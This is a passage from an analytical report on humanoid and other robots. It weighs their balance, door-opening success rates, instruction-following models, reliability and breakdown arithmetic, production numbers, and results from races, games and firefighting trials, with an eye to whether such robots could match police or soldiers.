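Researchers often test balance by shoving or kicking the robot, and a well-trained humanoid usually recovers with a quick step or two. These tests are poor evidence of how it would cope with wrestling, because each push is normally followed by a pause. An officer would push again before the robot had recovered, or hold on to it, which changes the weight and forces the controller has to handle.

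Calvert also reports falls without anyone interfering. In July 2024 Nadia tried to go through three doors in a row. It was through the first after 16 seconds and the second after 53, then fell in the third doorway at 90 seconds. In another session the robot fell every time it tried to walk through a door that was already open, because its planned footsteps included difficult sidesteps meant for a door with a spring closer. An operator made an easier plan in about a minute and a half, and it worked. Without the operator, the robot would presumably have kept repeating the old plan.

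Some humanoids, including the G1, can now get up from their front or back within seconds on a flat, clear floor. But in Calvert's guide to operating his system, the robot starts the session on a hoist instead of getting up by itself. Two officers standing next to a fallen robot can also reach it before it gets up.

### Getting through a door

Doors are a good test because a robot has to get through them to search any building. It must find the handle, turn it against a spring and follow the door as it swings, all without falling over. It can open a push door by walking forward, but a pull door swings towards it, so it has to step out of the way, hold the door open and walk round the edge. In one of Calvert's timed runs, Alex, his laboratory's newest humanoid, took 45 seconds to get through a pull door: 12 to approach, 4 to release the latch, 15 to pull the door out of the way and 14 to walk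 through. A push door took it about half a minute.

Robots get through a door much more reliably when they have trained on a simulated copy of it. In *Video2DoorTraversal*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) filmed each of five real doors once with a phone. Their software turned each video into a simulated door with the right dimensions, hinge and handle. An AI agent then worked out how to get a simulated robot through it, correcting its own failed attempts. The team used 200 successful runs per door to train the control network. The real robot, which had wheels on its legs and an arm on top, went through these doors in 169 of 175 attempts. On three similar door it had not trained on, it succeeded in 25, 31 and 29 of 35 attempts. The failure rate was about 3% on familiar doors and 19% on unfamiliar ones, even though they were all push doors of much the same kind.

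| Robot | Test | Successes | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, a quadruped with an arm | Full passage | 20 of 20 and 18 of 20 | 10 s in one run | Calvert, citing Zhang and colleagues |
| Unitree A2-W with an arm | Full passage, five familiar push doors | 169 of 175 | about 13 s | Tang and colleagues |
| Unitree A2-W with an arm | Full passage, three unfamiliar push doors | 85 of 105 | not listed | Tang and colleagues |
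| DoorMan humanoid | Full passage, push and pull doors | 83%, number of attempts not given | 15.4 s on average | Xue and colleagues, Calvert |
| Alex | Approach and opening, one push door | 11 of 11 | not listed | Calvert |
| Alex | Approach and opening, one pull door | 12 of 12 | not listed | Calvert |
| Unitree H1-2 | Opening only, one pull door | 32 of 32 | about 9 s | Calvert |

Calvert compared all the published success rates he knew of for robots opening doors, and found most of them in the same range as his own. He left out DoorMan's 83% because the paper does not give the number of attempts, which could be as few as six. Experienced operators steering the same humanoid through a virtual-reality headset succeeded 80% of the time, and beginners 60%. If there were only a few attempts, DoorMan's lead over the experts could come down to one of them. Its advantage in speed is clearer, since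 it took roughly a quarter less time than the experts did. Xue and colleagues explain that the headset gave operators no feel for the springs in the handle and the hinge, so a robot controlled by a person won't necessarily handle a door better than one acting on its own.

Calvert's own unbroken runs are less conclusive than they look. A robot with a true success rate of 76% would manage 11 openings in a row about one time in twenty, and one with a rate of 91% would manage 32 in a row about as often. (His user guide gives 33 instead of 32.) Each series used one laboratory door in one session, with an operator present, and he stopped before anything failed. He says the system is not 100% reliable.

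Calvert's repeated tests also end with the door open and the robot still outside. The walking controller was working badly at the time, and he judged that repeated passages might damage the robot beyond repair. He blames the walking rather than the software that finds and turns the handle, which seems fair, but a robot has to get through the doorway without falling before it can search a room. His claim to be competitive with learned systems on speed is also a little generous, because it compares his fastest single run, 14 seconds through a push-bar door, with DoorMan's average. However, his robots carried all their cameras and computers, while ANYmal relied on motion-capture cameras around the room and DoorMan on a separate computer.

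The thesis also includes two tests in which a person resisted the robot. In April 2024 a colleague spoiled five of Nadia's attempts to open a door by holding it shut, yanking it back when it began to open, and pushing the robot's arm away from the handle. Nadia tried a sixth time and got through after 44 seconds. In March 2026 a person spoiled four of Alex's attempts on another door, then stood in the doorway. Alex waited until the person moved and finished in 65 seconds. This persistence is useful, but both robots got through because the person let them. Someone who kept hold of the door or stayed in the doorway could have kept them out.

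The closest thing to a building search is a demonstration Nadia gave in July 2024 for the US Office of Naval Research, one of the thesis's funders. In 7 minutes 45 seconds, it searched three rooms, went through doorways five times, cleared a recycling bin out of the way and found a hidden object after moving a couch. It took 101 seconds to get from the first room to the second door and into position to pull it open, which would have given a police team clearing the same rooms plenty of time to hear it coming.

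Getting Alex through the break room door, outside the laboratory, took the researchers nearly two hours of retuning, even though they started from a mirrored version of a behaviour that already worked on a laboratory door. Calvert considers this quick, and estimates that retraining a system like DoorMan for a new kind of door would take days. But a robot entering a stranger's house could not rely on two hours of expert help per door. DoorMan needed no retuning for its real test doors, which it had never seen before, and this is a strong argument for the learned approach despite its failures. All of these doors opened with a handle or a push bar, whereas a locked or barricaded door requires tools or force.

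### Following instructions

A door controller does one job. Vision-language-action models aim to let one network do many jobs on request, and Tommoro Robotics (2026), in *Habilis-β*, describes a typical design. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. An image encoder turns the picture from each camera into a set of numbers.
2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text, combines these with the instruction, for example to pick up an object.
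3. A second network, the "action expert", adds the current positions of the robot's joints. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements.
4. The robot carries out some or all of that sequence, looks again, and repeats the cycle.

The action expert learns from recordings of people operating the robot. Engineers mix random noise into a recorded movement, and the network learns which way to adjust the numbers to get back to the original. Refining a movement usually takes ten or more passes through the network. Tommoro, which developed Habilis-β, cut this to two so that the robot could look again sooner, which matters when the scene is changing. The network that Tang and colleagues used predicts 100 commands at a time. At 25 commands a second, a robot that carried out all of them before looking again would spend four seconds acting on an old picture.

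Most published success rates come from separate attempts, with a person resetting the scene in between. Tommoro instead ran each model for an hour on the RB-Y1, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. The robot had to pick objects from two bins and drop them into boxes moving along a conveyor. Tommoro counted an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time or an operator stopped it, and someone then reset the scene. The last column below is 3,600 seconds divided by the average time between interventions.

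| Model | Training data | Tasks completed | Success rate | Interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Standard | 19 | 19.6% | 78 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Standard | 33 | 33.0% | 67 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Tommoro's | 63 | 57.7% | 46 |
| π0.5 | Tommoro's | 79 | 67.5% | 38 |
| Habilis-β | Tommoro's | 124 | 82.7% | 26 |

Even the best model needed help every 137 seconds, on a job for which the company had collected about ten hours of demonstrations. The developer ran the comparison itself, and rival models might do better if their own makers ran them. Some interventions were only for slowness, which would matter more in a gunfight than in a warehouse. Much of the difference between models comes from their training data. Tommoro's recordings include hours of unstructured handling and long runs in which each task begins wherever the last one ended, so they contain messy situations and recoveries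 from them. With those recordings, π0.5 completed four times as many tasks as before.

In simulation, Tommoro trained its model to speed up movements that needed little precision. The model then completed more than twice as many tasks per hour at about the same success rate, but interventions rose from about 50 to 92 an hour because more attempts also meant more failures.

π0.5 comes from the US company Physical Intelligence, which has shown it tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. So these models can carry a skill into an unfamiliar room. But the same model managed only one conveyor task in five after standard training for the job, and its maker's films of tidy bedrooms would have been a poor guide to that result. The 81% that Tang and colleagues measured on unfamiliar doors is probably a better indication of what a well-trained robot can do one step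 away from its training.

### Twenty steps in a row

A mission consists of many steps, and a robot that usually succeeds at each one will often fail at the whole. If every step has the same chance of success *p*, and the steps are independent, then

chance of completing *n* steps = *p*ⁿ

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time on each of 20 steps would complete all 20 about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At the 81% success rate that Tang and colleagues found on unfamiliar doors, a robot would get through all five doorways in Nadia's demonstration about 35% of the time. At their 97% rate for familiar doors, it would do so 84% of the time.

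If the robot can retry each failed step once, it fails a step only when both attempts fail. Its success rate per step then rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of completing all 20 steps rises to 95%. This assumes that the robot notices every failure and can always try again. The last column of the table shows its chances if it can retry only half of its failures.

| Success per attempt | 20 steps, no retry | One retry after every failure | One retry after half of failures |
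|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 32% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 90% |

A robot that plays mahjong shows how much retrying can achieve. Players must repeatedly pick up and place small tiles, and one dropped tile can spoil the rest of the game. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games*, fitted their robot with touch sensors that detect a bad grasp. The software records a move as done only after the sensors confirm it. If a grasp fails, the robot finds the tile and tries again. With these retries, 99.8% of grasps succeeded, and the robot finished 89.3% of 122 games without human help. For comparison, 50 grasps in a row at 99.8% each would all succeed about 90% of the time.

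The researchers also split the work between programs. A vision-language model chooses the moves and checks whose turn it is, while smaller, faster programs locate the tiles and guide the hand. The system became less reliable when a single model did both jobs. A robot in a fight would face the same problem with much less time, because the model best able to judge the situation is usually also the slowest.

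Retries work well at a table because a dropped tile stays put and the other players wait. A robot that fails to open a door gives the people behind it several more seconds when it tries again, and a robot that falls down a staircase may not get a second attempt. Attempts are also not independent if somebody is causing the failures. If a person is holding the door shut, for example, every attempt will fail for as long as they hold it.

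### Where machines do better than people

Machines can react much faster than people when the things they must react to are known in advance. In results published in 2023, Swift, an autonomous drone built by researchers at the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three champion drone pilots. The drone took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while the pilots took about 220.

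Robots take much longer to notice that a plan has gone wrong. In one of Calvert's tests, Alex was sorting balls when a person removed the one it was about to pick up, and it took 2.8 seconds to register that the pick had failed. After a hand slipped off a door handle, it took three or four seconds to start another attempt. Officers are also slower when they have to decide than when they only have to react, but most would notice within a second that an object they were reaching for was gone. A fast control loop therefore doesn't mean that a robot will respond quickly to a surprise.

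Robots have a clearer advantage in aiming, at least from a fixed mount. A motorised mount does not breathe or tremble, and it can hold the same point for hours. This is why armies have put remotely controlled, stabilised guns on vehicles for decades. A humanoid holding a rifle loses much of this benefit because its arms flex and its feet shift with every shot. Laboratory studies of humanoids generally measure walking and handling, so any estimate of how well one would shoot is mostly guesswork.

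Robots can also see in the dark if they have the right sensors. Many depth cameras, including the type that Tang and colleagues used, project their own infrared pattern and so work in an unlit room. However, officers with night-vision goggles can see that pattern, which gives away the robot's position. Ordinary colour cameras don't emit light, but they need it to see, and networks that use them can be sensitive to how much there is. When Xue and colleagues left varied lighting out of the training, success on simulated pull doors dropped from 81% to 56%. Tactical teams have night-vision and thermal equipment, so darkness helps a robot most against patrol officers with torches.

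### What the tests leave out

Hardly any of these experiments include an opponent. Zhao and colleagues explicitly state the usual assumption that the room's layout and good manners will keep people from interfering with the robot or its tiles. Swift did race against people, but they could beat it only by flying faster. Its makers also noted that Swift had never learned to take off again after a crash and finish the race, as a human pilot can, and that a change in lighting could disrupt its vision.

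Robots have had at least one serious test in darkness and smoke. In the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge in September 2021, teams of robots had an hour to search dark tunnels in Kentucky, with patches of smoke and intermittent radio contact. The winning team, which used quadrupeds and other machines, found 23 of 40 hidden objects. Robots would probably do better today, but those in the challenge had a human supervisor and nobody was trying to stop them.

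A label or pattern stuck to an object can also make an image-recognition network misidentify it, and people can be hard to recognise when they behave unusually. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has described an exercise in which US Marines spent days walking about so that engineers could train a camera system to detect them. Eight Marines then tried to reach the system undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. A current vision-language model would probably flag a moving box as suspicious, though it might take a second or two.

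Damage is the hardest thing to test because few groups will deliberately break a working humanoid. In a 2015 experiment, a small six-legged robot with broken or missing legs found a new way to walk in under two minutes, but it had more legs than it needed to walk. Humanoids in laboratories are mostly damaged by accident, and the damage is often minor. Calvert warns that the fingers on the hand he used can break if they clip something while reaching for a handle.

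## How often robots break down at work, and how many exist

Robots also break down without being hit. Bearings wear out, cables fray where joints bend, and electronics fail in the heat. Breakdowns are unlikely to decide a two-minute fight, but they greatly affect whether a robot can hold a building for three days and how many robots a force could keep in the field.

### The arithmetic of breakdowns

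Engineers describe reliability by the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of operating hours between breakdowns. If breakdowns happen at random and at a steady rate, then

chance of lasting *t* hours = exp(−*t* / MTBF)

where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*. A robot with an MTBF of 500 hours has only a 37% chance of running for 500 hours without a breakdown, because a minority of long runs pulls up the average. A second formula gives availability, the share of time a machine is fit for use:

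availability = MTBF / (MTBF + repair time)

A robot that needs all its joints will fail more often than any one of them, because the failure rates add up. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that each motor has a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours. A robot that needs 20 of these motors would then have a motor failure once every 500 hours on average. Each motor has a 99.3% chance of lasting 72 hours, but the chance that all 20 last that long is 87%, and the chance that ten such robots all do is about 24%.

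Few missions would need all ten, though, and a few spare robots can make up for these breakdowns over three days. At least eight of the ten would have an 86% chance of still working after 72 hours, and sending 13 would give a 91% chance of having at least ten left. In a siege as long as the 51-day one at Waco, each robot would have only a 9% chance of lasting without repair, so about 116 would be needed at the start to have ten left on average.

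The assumed robot is simpler than a real one, which also has gearboxes, cables, sensors and a computer that can fail. According to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), a Chinese news report, Boston Dynamics' Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. If each had one motor of the assumed quality, the MTBF would drop to 179 hours and the chance of lasting 72 hours without a failure to 67%. Some failures wouldn't disable the robot, since a humanoid with a dead wrist can still walk and block a corridor, though it probably couldn't with a dead knee. The calculation also assumes a steady failure rate, but real machines tend to fail more often when they are new, because of manufacturing faults, and when they are old, because of wear.

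Repair time matters as much as the failure rate. The next table assumes that the robot runs continuously except during repairs.

| MTBF | Repair takes 4 hours | Repair takes 3 days | Repair takes 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 h | 96% | 58% | 23% |
| 500 h | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| 2,000 h | 99.8% | 97% | 86% |

A robot that breaks down often but has a technician and spare parts beside it is usable more of the time than one that breaks down a fifth as often but waits three days for each repair.

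### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

The most detailed record of a humanoid robot working in a factory comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02 robots placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. The maker names the model in Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, and a BMW vice president confirms it in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, adding that Figure 03 will follow in a logistics job. BMW Group had also named Figure 02 when it announced an earlier trial of several weeks. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) wrongly credits Figure 03 in its prologue but correctly credits Figure 02 in a later chapter. Figure redesigned parts of the robot after the BMW job, so Figure 03 may be more reliable, but that would have to be measured separately.

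Figure reports an 11-month deployment in which its Figure 02 robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts. The robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, so 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of working days. The rest of the 11 months presumably went on installation and testing. At three parts per cycle, the robot completed about 30,000 cycles, averaging one every 150 seconds of runtime, while the job required a cycle of 84 seconds. Stoppages elsewhere on the line or slow work in the early months could explain the difference, but Figure does not address it.

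The forearm failed most often. It packs three joint movements into a small space, where heat builds up. In Figure 02, a circuit board in the forearm passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. In Figure 03, the wrist motors communicate directly with the main computer, which eliminates the board and its moving cables.

Figure describes the hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no number, so nobody outside the company can calculate the mean time between failures (MTBF). Five failures in 1,250 hours would mean an MTBF of 250 hours, and ten would mean 125. Even 1,250 hours without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the MTBF is above about 420 hours, assuming a steady failure rate.

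Figure is just as vague about how often its robots need human help. It aimed for no interventions, meaning that nobody would have to pause or reset the robot during a shift, and for all three parts to be in place in more than 99% of cycles. Assembly Magazine pointed out that Figure did not share how well the robots met these goals. At the required pace, a 99% success rate would still mean about four bad cycles per shift. Interventions matter as much as breakdowns here because a robot waiting for a reset is out of action even if every motor works. In Tommoro's conveyor test, the best model needed help 26 times an hour.

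Digit, a humanoid from the Oregon company Agility Robotics, has worked for much longer. Agility's *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) describes its work at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. The robots lift totes (plastic crates) on and off conveyors and carts, and stack them on the floor. Agility doesn't give the number of hours, failures or interventions at the site. According to Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026), the company claims more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites. That is about 50 times as many hours as Figure logged at BMW, and enough for a good estimate of the MTBF if Agility published its failures.

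Those hours are the total for a whole fleet, however. Interesting Engineering puts the number of Digits in service at around 75, an average of under 900 hours each, or about five weeks of non-stop running. It also relays a Wall Street Journal report confirming that Digit has worked daily eight-hour shifts since early 2025 at a South Carolina plant owned by the car-parts maker Schaeffler. That report is the nearest thing to outside confirmation of a long working record for any humanoid, but it doesn't cover how often the robot broke down.

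Agility's accounts offer indirect evidence of how often its robots break down. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, reports that Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year on software and maintenance for each robot, a tenth of what the robot costs to build, and assumes a working life of five years. In 2025, Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, which is mainly robots at customer sites. The equipment was valued at $15.9 million at the end of the year. Agility doesn't specify what it wrote off, but Sankar suspects it was older robots that didn't last five years. That is plausible, although a company can also retire a working robot because a better model is coming.

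Many of the 65,000 hours described as "paid work" may have been trials, or work at a steep discount. In the accounts, the revenue line that covers robot subscriptions, training and other services came to only $213,349 in 2025. Sankar notes that this would pay for about 25 months of one robot's work at the $8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for its next model.

Atlas has no record of production work yet. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026) reports that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, opened a centre in Georgia in September 2026 where Atlas practises sorting car parts in a copy of a factory. Human trainers control the robots remotely, according to IT之家, and Hyundai plans to first deploy them at a production site in 2028. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From robot stunts to real work* says researchers stand nearby and follow every movement on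 monitors.

### An android at a world fair

The frankest account of breakdowns is *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (Shinkawa, Nakajima and colleagues, 2026), in which a university team describes an android it built and exhibited for about six months at Expo 2025 in Osaka. The team is reporting on its own machine, but it mentions the kind of stoppage that companies tend to leave out.

Yui is 1.2 metres tall, weighs 43.6 kg and moves on a wheeled base. It has 55 degrees of freedom, many of them in its face. The team built two and put one on display at a time, behind ropes, where it mostly replayed recorded speech and gestures. Together, the two units ran for about 1,131 hours over 113 days of the six-month display, so visitors could see Yui on roughly three days in five. Rain caused some closures and faults caused others, but Shinkawa and colleagues don't say how many of each.

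Motors and mechanical parts had problems, and the team kept the exhibition going by replacing components and adjusting software. Critical failures still closed it for several days at a time, despite the second unit. The battery also wore down, and by the last two weeks it could no longer last a full day, so the team ran Yui from an external power supply. At a later event in Kanazawa, visitors talked through Yui for about two minutes each. Malfunctions spoiled the data from 15 of 118 participants, and worn hands limited how far the fingers could move.

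A commercial humanoid should be more durable than Yui, which is a research prototype. But Yui had an easier job than a patrolling robot, since it didn't have to walk, lift anything or keep its balance.

| Robot and work | Hours | Output | Failures | Human help | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading parts at BMW | over 1,250 | over 90,000 parts | "Minimal", mostly in the forearm | Target of zero, no result | Figure |
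| Digit, moving totes at GXO | not given | over 100,000 totes | not given | not given | Agility Robotics |
| Digit, nine customer sites | over 65,000 | not given | not given | not given | Agility, relayed by Crowe |
| Atlas, training at Hyundai | not given | no production work yet | not given | Trainers steer it | The Korea Times, IT之家 |
| Yui, exhibition in Osaka | about 1,131 for two units | 113 days on display | No count, some closed the exhibit for days | Team repaired it throughout | Shinkawa and colleagues |

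### Without the technician

All these robots worked in places their owners had chosen, with mains power nearby and people who knew the machine. Factories also keep objects in predictable places. GeekWire reports that Agility is designing the next version of Digit to work alongside people without safety barriers, which implies that the current version needs them. Hyundai's vice chairman, responding to fears of job losses, said that humans would still have to operate, train and maintain the robots, according to IT之家.

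A robot surrounded by police would have no technician or deliveries of parts, so its repair time in the availability formula would be indefinitely long. It would probably stay out of action after its first serious breakdown. Mud, dust and rain would make that breakdown happen sooner, but there is no published mean time between failures for a humanoid outdoors from which to estimate how much sooner.

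Robots might repair each other. An AI system could diagnose a fault from motor data and guide another robot through the repair, and designers could make limbs that detach in one piece. But changing a wrist motor takes more delicate hand work than opening a door, and the forearm, which a robot mechanic would need for the job, was the part that failed most at BMW. The robots would also have to carry spare parts or take them from other robots.

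Breakdowns matter least in a short fight. Even a robot that breaks down every 20 hours on average has a 99% chance of getting through ten minutes without a breakdown. In a long gunfight, enemy fire is a much greater danger than wear. If enemy fire disabled a robot after five hours on average, raising its average time between breakdowns from 500 to 1,000 hours would keep it in action only about a minute and a half longer on average. Reliability matters most during the long periods of marching, guarding and waiting that make up most of a siege or a war.

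Wheeled and tracked machines have an advantage because they have fewer parts that must all work. Counting only motor failures, a tracked carrier with two drive motors of the assumed quality would have an MTBF of 5,000 hours and a 99% chance of lasting 72 hours. Tracks, cables and radios also fail, but a mechanic with ordinary tools can replace many of these parts in the field.

### How many humanoids there are

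Estimates of worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 18,000, according to Interesting Engineering. One of the analysts behind those estimates put the 2024 total at only 2,500. About 90% of production is Chinese. Unitree reported in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. AgiBot announced its 10,000th humanoid at the end of March 2026. Unitree's figure is more reliable than AgiBot's because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus. Unitree estimates that Figure and Agility each shipped about 150.

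There is no full count of humanoid robots for 2026 yet. Unitree and AgiBot had together built about 21,000 by the middle of the year. Including other makers and later production, probably between 25,000 and 50,000 existed by October 2026, though some will already be broken or obsolete.

| Maker | Output so far | Plan or target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | about 11,000 built | none listed | Interesting Engineering |
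| AgiBot | 10,000 built by March 2026 | none listed | Interesting Engineering |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 of its Walker S2 by the end of 2025 | capacity for 5,000 a year in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027 | Interesting Engineering |
| Figure | over 350 of Figure 03 by April 2026 | none listed | Interesting Engineering |
| Tesla | none confirmed from its new production line by July 2026 | to start production "soon" | Interesting Engineering |
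| Agility | about 75 Digits in service | about 800 of the next model in 2027, 7,000 by 2030, up to 25,000 by 2035 | Interesting Engineering, Crowe |
| Boston Dynamics | not published | 25,000 for Hyundai and Kia plants, and a factory for up to 30,000 a year | The Korea Times |

The plans are uncertain. Elon Musk predicted that thousands of Tesla's Optimus humanoids would be working in the company's factories by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 Tesla was still installing the production line. Agility's order book consists of one contract for 1,000 robots, which depends on the company reaching certain milestones, according to GeekWire. Hyundai's plan is more credible than most because Hyundai owns the robots' maker and has factories to put them in, but it gives no timetable more specific than "the next few years".

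The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty military personnel and more than 700,000 state and local police officers, about two million people in total, not counting reserves. These soldiers and police outnumber all the humanoid robots in the world by between 40 and 80 to one. The robots are also spread among many owners, who mostly use them for research. Interesting Engineering reports that 70 to 74% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 went to universities and research institutions, and about 9% went to industrial work.

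This advantage in numbers may not last. A factory's output sets a ceiling on how many robots can be in service at once:

robots in service = robots built per year × average life in years

Boston Dynamics' planned factory could sustain a fleet of 150,000 robots if it ran at full capacity and each robot lasted five years, as Agility assumes for its own. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that makers would ship 1.4 million humanoids a year by 2035. At that lifespan, those shipments would eventually sustain seven million robots, more than three times the number of American soldiers and police combined. Forecasts of the humanoid market in 2035 range from about $9 billion to $251 billion, so they offer little guidance, but prices are falling as optimists expect. The average Unitree humanoid cost about $85,000 in 2023 and $25,000 in 2025.

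War would shorten the average life in the formula. If a robot lasted a month at the front, a factory building 30,000 a year could keep only 2,500 in the field. Ukrainian firms build simpler wheeled and tracked robots by the thousand for the front. A humanoid is much harder to replace because it needs 20 to 40 precision gears called harmonic reducers. One Japanese company, Harmonic Drive Systems, holds an estimated 80 to 85% of the world market for these gears, and China processes roughly 90% of the magnets that powerful joint motors need. These suppliers would find it hard to expand quickly in a war. A government trying to stop a robot force from replacing its losses could start by cutting off their deliveries.

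## Humanoid robots in races, shows and military trials

Races and contests are a useful check on makers' claims about their robots. Companies choose what to publish about their robots' working hours, but they can't hide a fall in front of a crowd and television cameras. Military trials should be a better check because they involve jobs that soldiers need done, but armies and their suppliers publish little about how the robots perform.

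### From Pomona to the Beijing half-marathon

The hardest public contest for humanoids so far is probably the 2015 final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California. DARPA, the US military's research agency, designed the challenge with the Fukushima nuclear accident in mind. Each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross or clear rubble, and climb stairs. Operators guided the robots remotely, and DARPA deliberately disrupted their link while the robot was indoors.

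Of the 23 teams, three completed all eight tasks. The winner, a South Korean robot that could kneel and roll on wheels, took 44 minutes 28 seconds. A healthy person would probably have finished in about ten minutes. IHMC, the Florida institute whose door tests Calvert describes, came second. Many other robots fell, some while trying to open the door. Still, the contest tested doors, stairs, tools and a vehicle in one run, the combination that supporters of humanoid soldiers care about.

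Beijing's half-marathons test less, since the robots only have to run or walk 21 km on a closed road. In the first, in April 2025, 6 of 21 robots finished, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). Operators guided them throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Tiangong Ultra, made by the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won in 2:40:42, with one fall and three battery changes. Four batteries for 21 km is about 5 km each, close to the range calculated earlier for a walking G1.

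A year later, a robot called Lightning, from the smartphone maker Honor, won the race in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. More than 100 teams took part. AP's *A Humanoid Robot Sprints to Victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots found their own way round the course, while people steered the rest by remote control.

The organisers favoured autonomous robots by multiplying the times of remote-controlled ones by 1.2, according to ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026). Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that another Honor robot, steered by a person, finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds. That was about two minutes faster than the autonomous robot, which won because the multiplier raised the steered robot's time to just under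 58 minutes.

Lightning averaged 7 m/s, nearly three times the highest manufacturer-listed top speed in the table of robots on sale. Its performance is strong evidence that engineers can design a humanoid whose motors stay cool enough for a long run. By comparison, the G1 that Inami and colleagues prepared for athletics was close to overheating after less than eight minutes.

The race was a poor test of how robots cope when something gets in their way. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots race past humans to set Beijing half-marathon record* that the human runners had a parallel track to avoid collisions. Teams could pick up fallen robots and set them going again. Lightning hit a barricade in the final sprint and fell, and staff had to get it back on its feet metres from the finish, so police chasing it could have caught it there.

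### Faster than Usain Bolt

Beijing's second World Humanoid Robot Games, held from 22 to 26 August 2026, were much larger than the first. Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) reports 666 teams with 2,056 robots in 51 events, up from 280 teams and just over 500 robots in 2025. Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds.

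| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 88 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| 400 m with obstacles | not listed | 4 min 11.44 s | no equivalent |

The 2025 sprint time comes from BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026). Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives "over 12 seconds" for that year, which looks like a mix-up with the robot's 12.86-second improvement.

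Robots from several teams beat Bolt's time during the week. Besides Tiangong Ultra, they included Honor's Lightning, which ran 8.94 seconds. Remote control doesn't explain all of the progress. According to BBC Science Focus' *Robots just held their own (very chaotic) athletic games* (2026), the 2026 rules banned any human control in track events such as the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay. The article doesn't list the 100 metres among them.

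AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that several runners, including the champion, failed to stop after the finish and crashed into a padded barrier. Sparks flew, staff sprayed robots with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. A robot averaging 11.6 m/s (42 km/h) could get away from two officers on foot if the road were straight and empty. It could not outrun their car, and it would have to brake at the first corner, which several of these robots failed to do after the finish.

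Some of the speed also came from building robots for the event. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 cm before the Games, and that roboticists consider sprinting on a known course much easier than folding laundry. The obstacle race supports their view. *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the winner's time as 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, an average of 1.6 m/s. That is a little faster than a person walks and less than a sixth of the speed of the 400-metre winner on the flat. In the same article, the head of the team behind Tiangong Ultra said that falling was normal in competition and that his robots also trained to get up quickly.

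The robots' strength was less impressive than their speed. NDTV's *Weightlifting Robot Loses Balance, Crashes Into Judges' Table* (2026) reports that the weightlifting winner lifted 16 kg overhead and that another competitor lost its balance and fell onto the judges' table. Many untrained adults could lift 16 kg overhead. In the kickboxing, the robots fought each other in weight classes, under rules. Reuters' *Faster, stronger, (occasionally) upright* (2026) shows two Unitree machines in the 80 kg quarter-finals. A robot that can beat another robot of its own weight may still lose badly to a person who grabs hold of it.

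The most informative event was a firefighting test at a real fire station, six days before the opening ceremony. *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026) reports that each robot had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, find and close three valves of different types, and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Nobody told the teams in advance which valves would be open or where the substances would be. The robots also had to work in rain and changing light.

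Twelve teams competed that day, and three finished. A team with a Tiangong robot, from the same family that broke the sprint record the following week, completed one of three tasks. One of the successful robots needed two attempts to line up its hand with the extinguisher and was slower than a firefighter. Some robots had wheels instead of feet. Team members in virtual-reality headsets were adjusting their robots remotely shortly before the runs, so it isn't clear how autonomous the robots were.

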